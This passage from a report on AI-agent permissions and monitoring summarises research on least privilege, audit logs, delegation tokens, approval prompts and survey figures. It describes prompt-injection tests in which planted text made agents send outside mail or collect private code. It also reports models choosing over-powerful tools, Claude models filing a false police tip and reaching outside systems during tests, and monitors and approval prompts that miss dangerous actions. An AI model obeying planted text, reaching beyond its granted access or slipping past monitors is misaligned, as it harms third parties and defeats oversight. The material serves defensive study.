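Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to the steps of a task. Their *capability-step exposure* is the number of permissions an agent could use but did not need at each step, added up over all steps. For example, a task might require an agent to read a message, edit a spreadsheet and send a reply, with one permission for each step.

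| How the agent gets permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start, kept throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, half the exposure comes from granting permissions too early and half from keeping them too long. Granting permissions later fixes only the first problem. The total does not distinguish between the two, so Yu and colleagues report exposure after last use separately. They also count the permissions an agent still holds when the task ends.

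They replayed 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps under these three arrangements. Average exposure was 26, 13 and 0, respectively. Exposure after last use was 13 in both of the first two arrangements. A fourth arrangement, which gave the agent every permission in its field of work, had an average exposure of 117.

In a separate test, a small language model handled a mail task in which a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had ended. The test covered only one task and one model. The step-by-step arrangement also relied on perfect information about what each step required, which no real system has.

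### Finding out what a task needs

Calculating excess requires knowing which permissions a task needs. One way to find out is to remove a permission and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the permissions requested in coding agents' instruction files. Its program removes one permission at a time and marks that permission as unnecessary for the task if the agent's work still passes its tests. This method can give the wrong result when two permissions are substitutes. If either of two permissions lets the agent read a file it needs, the program marks both as unnecessary, because the agent can still read the file when only one is removed.

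*Permission Denied* (2026) describes a similar but broader test that restricts a coding agent's network, file and system privileges and measures how its success and costs change.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined Microsoft's and Google's tables of which permissions allow which operations. For about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and directory, two or more sets of permissions were each sufficient, and each allowed something the others did not. The share for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these are not the rates working agents would encounter.

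In one of Xu's examples, a program needs to read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. It can use either a BigQuery permission that covers 286 operations or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across Google's cloud. The first is narrower, but 144 of its operations change something, compared with 61 for the second. Xu infers whether an operation changes something from the type of web request, which may be why the count for the read-only permission isn't zero. Someone worried about leaks might choose the first permission, while someone worried about damage might choose the second.

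Vendors' privilege scales don't always help with this choice. Either of two Microsoft permissions is enough to list and create OAuth permissions. One covers 355 operations and the other covers 11, but Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose among sets of permissions that were all sufficient for a task. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, the model chose a set that contained no smaller sufficient set, which most tests would score as perfect. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another option was no worse on any of Xu's four risk measures and better on at least one. These measures were the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the set includes administrative functions.

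Reporting excess on several scales also avoids a misleading total. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) scores an agent's actions from 0 to 1 on six scales, including changing data, running code and reaching secrets. On each scale, the excess is the highest score the agent reached minus the score the task requires, or zero if the difference is negative. Blocked attempts count too, because they show what the agent tried to do.

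### Measuring missing access as well

A measure of excess can be gamed by refusing everything. Sharma and colleagues therefore use two scores to test defences, the programs that approve or refuse an agent's tool calls:

leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls tested

sufficiency = needed calls allowed ÷ needed calls tested, averaged over tasks

A defence that refuses every call has a leakage of 0, which is ideal, but its sufficiency is also 0. A defence that allows everything scores 1 on both.

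Researchers generated 10,471 test calls from 97 tasks and tried them on five defences. In one task, an agent has to raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. A good defence would allow that change and refuse to set the rent to 0.01. Progent, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task, allowed both changes, while CaMeL, which checks where the data in a call came from, refused both. Across all the tasks, two defences differed in leakage by less than 0.009, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of their tasks with the one that had slightly lower leakage. A company that compared only leakage would have seen almost no difference between them.

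### Setting permissions for each task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a program could choose permissions from a description of the task. It used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. A small language model learned from 500 of the tasks and then predicted the permissions for the other 100.

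Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions a weight of 1, 2 or 3, for a total of 31 units. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of this total. Also predicting permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. That figure is high partly because every agent started with all 15 permissions. The predictions removed 78.3% of the access that remained after the department limits.

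These reductions include permissions that the agent needed. In 23% of the test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission required to finish the job. The alternative to the trained model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model. At the settings used for the main comparison, Haiku withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 42%, while the trained model withheld a needed permission in 21% and granted an unneeded one in 23%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

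Noyan equates cutting the weighted total by 85% with cutting the security risk by 85%. That does not follow, because the one permission an attacker needs may be among those that remain. All the test tasks were legitimate, so the experiment does not show what happens when an attacker writes a misleading task description.

Noyan also tested a fallback for when the predictions fail. Agents get their department's permissions, but rules remove one permission from certain dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. In the three departments that held such combinations, the rules cut the weighted totals by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. Almost none of the blocked tasks needed both permissions in a combination, but the rules removed one because the department held both. Noyan suggests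 applying the rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

### Which tools agents choose

An agent with several permitted tools can pick a more powerful one than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had one task and six tools that could each complete it, three ordinary and three with broader powers. To check a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open email and files. The ordinary tools could return temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

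Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made models more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to one in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

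Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its over-privileged choices. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

The scenarios are more clear-cut than real work because reviewers discarded any in which it was unclear which tools were more powerful. Xu's results suggest that such cases are common in some real systems. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested. Still, the study is a good reason to be careful with usage logs. Even if a log shows that the reports agent used an administer permission last month, the task may not have required it.

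The models in this test could judge how powerful each tool was only from its description. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of ten models, also withholds privilege labels. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models with labels added. In a task to change an employee's manager, the normal personnel tool was labelled "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edited the employee database directly was labelled "administer, cost 8/10". In some runs the models were also told to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors. They were free to ignore both the labels and the instruction.

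The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, illustrate the main pattern:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the rate in the first column, the measure Yang and colleagues used. But the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. With DeepSeek-v3.2, labels reduced early use but raised use at any point from 62.9% to 71.3%.

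The content of the labels mattered, since labels giving each tool's typical response time did not reduce early use for any model. Privilege labels appeared to help Llama-3.1-8B, but with them it finished 45.2% of scenarios, down from 82.0%, partly because it started calling tools that did not exist.

The labels and the instruction are easy to add and worth using, but they don't replace limits on what an agent can do. Even with both, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool.

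### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues' *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes combining visible costs with enforced limits. The agent permanently holds a small *baseline* of permissions. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most the agent may request. The organisation's security team sets a *ceiling*, which lists combinations that no agent may hold, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two.

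Every permission above the baseline is on a *lease*, which ends automatically. More powerful permissions have shorter leases, and in the suggested settings an agent can keep a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20. Holding them uses up a *budget*, at a rate that depends on their weights and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = total weight of extra permissions × 1/(1 − p)

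Here p is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. With one of three properties, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget. Repeated requests also use extra budget, and the extra amount fades with time.

Suppose an agent has read untrusted messages, which is one of the three properties, and asks to read some public code. This permission uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also asks to change the code, it gains a second property, and the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The read permission now accounts for 3 units a minute instead of 1.5 because the agent can also change the code.

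The agent can see how many units its permissions use and can return permissions early. In a simulated repair job, an agent that read the code first and requested write access only when ready used 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

The budget also limits total exposure, however the agent behaves. Exposure is the weight of each extra permission multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it, added up across permissions. In the example, the budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so exposure over an hour can't exceed 600 + 300 = 900 unless the owner approves more. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction made the agent collect private code. The agent got into eight repositories before the budget stopped it from adding more, and the ceiling stopped it from publishing anything.

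Elastic least privilege is still a proposal. The simulation uses made-up settings, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence. They also say that cost does not measure how privileged an action is or how much harm it would probably do. Administrators set the cost to steer agents towards smaller requests, so a company should not use it to compare how dangerous two agents are. The limits cover only access that the system issues, and an attacker can still read a great deal of data within a few minutes of permitted access.

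The experiment with labels tests only part of this idea, because it did not include a budget that runs out. It suggests that showing costs will not be enough for most models.

### Access kept for emergencies

Administrators often object that unused access can still be essential. A permission to restore a database may go unused for three years until the company needs it to survive. The share-used measure would classify that permission as waste, and an automatic clean-up based on the measure would remove it. Noyan's blocked tasks show that this worry is reasonable, since even a system designed to predict what agents need often gets it wrong.

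However, needing access in an emergency doesn't mean needing to hold it every day. The company could move the reports agent's four administer permissions, worth 36 units, into a separate role that an on-call engineer can switch on for half an hour. Keeping those permissions in place adds 864 unit-hours of exposure every day, while switching them on for one emergency adds 18.

Agents are also poorly suited to holding emergency access, because errors make them more likely to use powerful tools. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful one in 8.1% of the scenarios that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran. When the first attempt at each ordinary tool failed, it used a powerful tool too early in 56.6%. In a real outage many tools fail at once, and an agent may be unable to tell a brief fault from a reason to override the normal controls.

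To handle emergencies, elastic least privilege passes requests that exceed the budget to the owner, who can approve extra budget for particular resources. The extra budget expires with the leases. This relies on the owner being available and reading the request. In the simulated attack, the request lapsed after 30 minutes without an answer. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

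For a few systems, even a short wait for access may be unacceptable, so it can be right to leave the permission in place. The inventory should then record the reason and who accepted the risk, and any use of the permission should trigger an alert. Staff should list these permissions separately and leave them out of the share-used figure, so that nobody removes them as excess. They should also practise the emergency procedure, for example by having the agent restore a copy of the database every few months, because a permission that nobody has tried for three years may no longer work.

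## Seeing what agents are doing now

A company can let an agent keep a powerful permission for emergencies and ask for an alert whenever the agent uses it. The alert works only if some system records each use, connects it to the right agent, and notifies a person who can act. A list of permissions doesn't help, because it covers only what an agent could do.

### Three separate questions

"Visibility" of an organisation's agents can mean knowing what they *may do*, what they *did*, or what they *are doing now*. What an agent may do depends on its permissions and effective access, which an inventory and a map can show even while the agent is switched off. Finding out what it did requires records made at the time. Seeing what it is doing now requires records that arrive within seconds, and is of little use without a way to stop the agent.

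An organisation can be good at one of these and bad at the others. A bank might know every permission its agents hold but not know which agent changed a customer's address last Tuesday. When a vendor promises full visibility, it's worth asking which of these its product covers.

Surapani and colleagues set a demanding standard for the second question. A person should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end.

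### What the records need to contain

To establish what an agent did, an investigator needs:

- an identity that no person or other program uses
- the name of the user or system whose authority the agent was using
- an entry for each tool call, with its arguments (the inputs the agent supplied) and its result
- a matching entry in the log of the resource, such as the database that made the change
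- a task number that appears on the original request and on every entry that followed from it

The arguments matter because an entry reading "delete record, succeeded" shows that a record has gone but not which one.

Comparing the agent's log with the log of a resource it uses, such as a database, can reveal gaps in either one. The agent's runtime records what the agent asked for, while the database records what changed. If the database shows a deletion that matches no tool call, someone may have used the agent's credential outside the agent. An agent that runs on a laptop may also be able to edit its own log file, but it probably can't edit the database's.

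To see what an agent is doing now, staff need the same entries within seconds and a screen that groups them by agent and task. They also need a stop control that they have tested.

### A deletion at 14:02

Suppose a company's customer database logs the deletion of record 4821 at 14:02 on a Tuesday, and the customer complains on Thursday. The company has an agent that merges duplicate records, and forty employees can give it work. What an investigator finds in the log depends on which of the four routes to access the company chose for the agent.

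| How the agent gets access | Account in the database's log | What the entry establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A sales manager's login | The sales manager | The manager, or something using the manager's login, deleted the record |
| A reused service account | svc-customers | One of the six programs that share the account deleted it |
| A long-lived API key | Key ending in 7Q | Somebody or something that had the key deleted it |
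| Its own identity | cleanup-agent-01 | The agent deleted it, unless someone else used its credential |

In the first case, the investigator would check the runtime's log. If it contains a tool call at 14:02 that deletes record 4821, the agent almost certainly deleted the record. If there is no such call, the manager is not necessarily to blame, because the agent could have written a short script that connected to the database without using a logged tool. Evidence that the manager was in a meeting at 14:02 would only rule out that they typed the command in person.

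Six programs share the service account, so the investigator has to work out which one deleted record 4821. Suppose the six together delete about two records a minute, and the clocks on their machines can be up to 30 seconds apart. The minute around 14:02 then contains about two other deletions, so matching log entries by time could point to the wrong program. Matching by record number would identify the right one, provided the programs log their arguments. If only five do, and none of their logs shows the deletion of record 4821, then the sixth program deleted it.

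For a request made with the API key, the best extra evidence is usually the network address it came from. The address of the server that runs the agent suggests that the agent sent the request, but anything else on that server could have sent it too. A request from an unfamiliar address could have come from a thief or from an employee working from home with a copy of the key.

The agent's own identity shows which agent acted, but not on whose behalf. With a task number, the investigator can find the original request: at 13:58 the sales manager asked the agent to merge the duplicate records for a customer called Hartley. Record 4821 belonged to a different Hartley. The company can now restore the record and tell the customer what happened, and it has no reason to suspect the other 39 employees. It still doesn't know why the agent treated the two Hartleys as one customer.

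### Recording delegation in tokens

Attribution gets harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the sales manager had asked a general assistant, which handed the job to the clean-up agent. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, lets a program hand in one token and receive another for the next step. The new token can carry the whole chain:

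```
{
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent-01",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, identifies the person whose authority is in use. The outer "act", or actor claim, identifies the program using that authority now, and the inner one identifies the program that had it before. If the database copies all this into its log, the 14:02 entry will show that the clean-up agent deleted the record with the manager's authority, after receiving the job from the assistant.

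But the actor claim is optional. The same standard allows impersonation, in which the new token contains only the manager's name, so the database's log looks the same as if the manager had lent the agent a password. Many services also log only the subject. Even a complete chain covers every call the agent makes until the token expires, so it doesn't show that the manager asked for this particular deletion. Under the standard, services are also supposed to ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request. A database that follows it would treat a deletion the same way whether the job came through the company's own assistant or an agent nobody had approved.

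Transaction tokens are a newer specification that ties authority to one piece of work. When a request enters the company's systems, a token service issues a short-lived, signed token with a unique number, the requester's identity and some details of the request. Each program passes the token along when it calls the next one. NIST describes the aim as carrying this context through chains of people and agents, so that authority narrows along the way. A database could then refuse a deletion that arrives with a token issued for a search.

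This works best when the details are known at the start, as they are when a customer buys a book. But the manager asked at 13:58 for duplicates to be merged, and the agent didn't choose record 4821 until four minutes later. Either the token must be broad enough to cover any record, or the agent must request a new one at each step. In the second case, another program must judge whether each step fits the original request, which is the hard part. The tokens are also meant for use within one organisation or group of systems that trust each other, so the chain may not extend into an outside supplier's system.

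### Linking the steps of a run

Engineers developed a way to follow one request through many programs so they could find faults and delays. In OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what programs do, the whole run is a *trace* and each step is a *span*. A span has a name, start and end times, its own ID, the ID of the step that led to it, and the trace ID. Each program passes the trace ID to the next one, usually in a request header. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI agents, with separate spans for model calls and tool calls.

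A trace could show the steps that led to the deletion: the manager's request, the assistant's handover, a search that returned two Hartleys, and a failed attempt to merge them. A token would not show the search or the failed merge.

Engineers designed traces for fixing faults, so they have weaknesses as evidence. Many teams keep only a sample to save money. If a team keeps one trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that it discarded the one for 14:02. Arguments and results are often missing because teams have to choose to record them. Trace numbers carry no signature, so a faulty or hostile program can attach its work to somebody else's trace. If one program in the middle doesn't pass the number on, everything after it looks like a separate run.

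Tokens and traces therefore work best together. A team can store the transaction number in the trace and the trace number in the database's log, so an investigator who finds one can look up the other. It should also keep every trace that includes a change or a deletion, and sample the rest.

### The missing reason

None of these records contains the agent's reason for acting. The model may have written an explanation of its choice, which is worth keeping as a clue, but the explanation can be wrong or leave out what influenced the choice.

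The full text the model received before the tool call is more useful evidence. It includes the model's instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier calls. An investigator who has this text can check whether the first Hartley's file contained a note to "remove the other account". To test whether the note mattered, the investigator can run the same step many times with and without it, using a copy of the database. A single rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. But if the agent deleted the record in 30 of 50 runs with the note and in none of 50 without it, the note very probably contributed. The test requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by then.

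### How often the chain breaks

The deletion passed through five steps: the manager's request, the assistant, the clean-up agent, the tool server and the database. To trace it from end to end, an investigator needs each step to have logged the event correctly and linked it to the right task. Suppose each step manages this 95% of the time, and that failures at one step have nothing to do with failures at another. The share of actions that an investigator can trace is then

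0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Of every 1,000 deletions, about 226 would have a gap somewhere in the chain.

| Steps in the chain | Each step works 95% of the time | Each step works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

Failures are often related in practice. If five steps each work for 95% of actions, between 75% and 95% of actions remain traceable. The figure is 95% if the steps always fail together, for example because a single faulty log server causes every failure, and 75% if no two steps ever fail on the same action.

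The average can still mislead, because the gaps are probably not spread evenly. An agent's improvised script is less likely than a routine tool call to carry a task number, and more likely to be what an investigator is looking for. A team can measure its own figure by having agents make 50 harmless changes and asking a colleague who wasn't involved to trace each one back to its request. The failures will also show at which step the task number is lost.

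Practitioners describe similar problems. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the problems people have when monitoring AI systems in use. They started with 23 papers and drew up draft categories. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and followed citations until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' remarks by theme.

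Participants identified fragmented logging as the barrier to monitoring a system's infrastructure. They found it hard to log events across machines and services that no single system controls. Communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant, according to one of the papers, so a live view of many agents always combines states from slightly different moments.

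The lack of standards affected every kind of monitoring. Participants had no agreed standard to check their monitoring against, were often unsure what to monitor, and did not always know what to do when they found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also note that identifiers for agents were immature and not standardised, which makes unexpected activity hard to follow.

The report lists problems but doesn't measure how common they are. Infrastructure monitoring came up relatively rarely in both the workshops and the papers, which could mean that it causes less trouble or that fewer people have studied it. The workshops took place more than a year and a half ago, before NIST published its tenets for agent identity, so some of the complaints about standards may be out of date.

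### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had plenty of records and still found some problems late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

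In one incident, a model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent a false tip through the police website. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police dated the tip to 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and took another nine days to inform the police, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

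Both organisations had a record of the event throughout. Anthropic had the transcript, the full text of the model's run, and the police had the tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the tip only after Anthropic told them where to look. The website had marked it as spam, which kept false information away from detectives and probably also explains why nobody noticed.

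A search for broken rules might also have missed the tip. Anthropic said the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other things, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The transcript doesn't establish why the model submitted the tip, either. Anthropic infers from it that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis could change this view, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

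Anthropic had found more serious cases earlier in the year, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The first three cases found dated back as far as April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing the transcripts until 23 July.

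That review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing set in August, and in it a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would take a person about 85 working years at one minute each. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

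These delays affect how long organisations should keep logs. An organisation that deletes them after 30 days would have had none left to search when the police tip came to light, and one that deletes them after 90 days would have lost its logs of the January case.

Anthropic published these cases itself. An organisation that never searches its logs won't find such cases to report, so a rise in reported incidents may mean that more people are looking. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had restricted live internet access in all its internal tests and extended its review beyond security tests. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Anthropic's detection tools blocked all the reported cases when staff tested them. That check is sensible, but it can't show how well the tools will handle new kinds of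 case.

### Stopping an agent in time

Reading logs sooner helps, but software can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. If an agent deletes one record a second, log entries arrive in batches every five minutes, and the person on duty takes four minutes to read the alert and respond, the agent could delete 540 records before it is stopped.

Checking a tool call before it runs avoids this delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and then alerts a person, so the agent has already stopped by the time the person investigates. The drawback is that every false alarm also ends a task.

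Staff still need to be able to stop an agent manually when the automatic check misses something. They have to do more than disable the agent's account, because a token may keep working until it expires, so it is safer to block the agent's calls at the gateway too. They also need to stop any sub-agents and cancel jobs the agent has scheduled.

A live view can also make an agent look harmless when it isn't, because ten minutes without new entries may mean either that the agent is idle or that the logging has failed. Staff can tell the difference if the logging program sends a signal every few seconds, whatever the agent is doing. To test the whole setup, they can start a harmless agent that writes one numbered line a second, press the stop button, and count the lines that appear afterwards.

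### What an approval proves

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, and organisations may offer the record of those approvals as evidence that people are in control. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure is for Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic attributes the rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The page describes a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. Anthropic introduced the feature in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

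The approval rate has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Neither percentage proves carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Measuring attention requires knowing which prompts people should have refused, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

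The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and its earlier tests were less favourable. In those tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the check. Still, so few testers refused the command that an organisation should not rely on prompts as its main safeguard.

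A log of approvals may also be short because the agent didn't have to ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

If the 14:02 deletion came with an entry reading "approved by sales manager, 14:01", the entry would show only that someone clicked a button in the manager's session. It would be better evidence if it also included the exact text of the prompt, how long the prompt was on screen, and how many others the manager had answered that hour. If the manager's session approved the prompt after half a second, and it was the sixtieth approval that afternoon, the approval is weak evidence of what the manager wanted. NIST makes the related point that habitual approval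 undermines the accountability prompts are supposed to provide.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that can't run. It can also ask reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many probably rejected a plan because it was poor work rather than dangerous, but they had evidently read it.

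### What watching costs

Many companies can afford to log everything their agents do, but not to review it all. Suppose 500 agents each make 2,000 tool calls a day, or one million in total. At 10 kilobytes per entry, the logs take up 10 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store. If an automated check examined every call and raised false alarms at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured on its own employees' coding work, it would raise about 4,000 a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 200 hours, or the full working day of 25 people.

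Nearly all of that effort would go to false alarms. If ten of the million calls were dangerous and the check caught 83% of them, staff would find about eight real problems among roughly 4,000 alerts, or one in 500. Staff who see 499 false alarms for every real one will soon treat alerts the way the testers treated prompts.

Anthropic avoids some of this by reporting each blocked action back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to do the job. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Other organisations could reserve immediate alerts for privileged actions and have someone read a small random sample of everything else. The sample won't catch much by itself, but reviewers can use it to estimate how much the alerts miss.

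An agent's logs also record what its users do. The clean-up agent's log shows when the sales manager started work, what the manager asked for, and how often the request had to be repeated. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider work out who the user was, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. Employees who feel watched may switch to AI tools on their personal accounts, which workshop participants already described as a blind spot. They have a good reason to hide their agents if managers can use the logs to judge performance. A company should therefore decide in advance who may read the logs and for what purposes, and tell its staff.

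The contents of a log can also be sensitive. If an agent reads 500 emails, a log with complete results contains a copy of all 500. If the customer in record 4821 had asked the company to erase their data, a log that kept the deleted record would still contain that data. The company could keep a short entry with the time, agent, user, task, operation and record number for a year or more, and store the full text separately for perhaps 90 days. An investigator seven months later could still establish what happened and for whom, but the full text, which is the best evidence of why, would be gone.

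Anyone who can read the full logs can read much of what every agent has read, so access to the logs should usually count as privileged. This applies to automated monitors too. They also read text written by strangers, so an instruction planted in an email could mislead the monitor as well as the agent. For this reason, Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations. As a result, it can't always tell whether an agent found a record number in the database or made it up.

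## How far to trust published figures on agents' access

Security vendors often claim that most AI agents are over-privileged. To check this, someone would have to count agents, list each one's permissions and compare them with what its task requires. The best-known figures from 2026 instead come from surveys of managers and security staff. Some of these figures are useful, but interpreting them requires knowing what respondents were asked.

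### Where the 74% comes from

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran one of the most detailed of these surveys online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

One question was how an agent's identity usually appears when it performs an action. Respondents could choose several answers:

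- 52% chose an application or workload identity.
- 43% chose a shared or generic service account.
- 36% chose the agent's own dedicated identity.
- 31% chose a human user's identity.
- 12% were unsure.

Baron summarises this by saying that most agents borrow an identity, but the survey did not count agents. A company with 99 agents that have their own identities and one that uses an employee's login would have ticked both answers.

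Organisations differ in who is mainly responsible for agents' access. It is the security team in 28% of them, developers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity specialists in 9%. Another 9% have no clear owner.

In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The survey's best-known figure, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish them, counts everyone else, including those who can usually tell. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator, so at least 37% of respondents said they could trace actions but did not say they could distinguish them very clearly. Their logs may be adequate for an investigation but awkward to read.

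The figure closest to "most agents are over-privileged" is that 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). This measures opinion about agents in general, not the share of agents with too much access. Suppose each respondent works at a different company with 50 agents. At the companies of those who agreed, 10 agents have too much access, and at the other companies none do. Ten cases could reasonably count as "often", yet fewer than 15% of all the agents would be over-privileged. The true share could also be far higher than 74%, because people may not know what access their agents have.

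A question about a specific practice produced a lower figure. When asked how often agents inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% of respondents answered "often" and 33% "sometimes". In addition, 18% reported using no agents. If they also answered the question that 74% agreed with, some of that agreement may have come from people with no agents to judge.

The findings were stated more strongly as they spread. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), says in a headline that over-privileged access "becomes widespread", but a single survey cannot show a change over time. It also says 85% of organisations use agents in production, which is impossible if 18% use none. The 85% seems to be everyone who did not tick "not used in production". ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t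 identify actions taken by AI agents* applies the 68% figure to workers, although it was a share of organisations.

### Five more surveys

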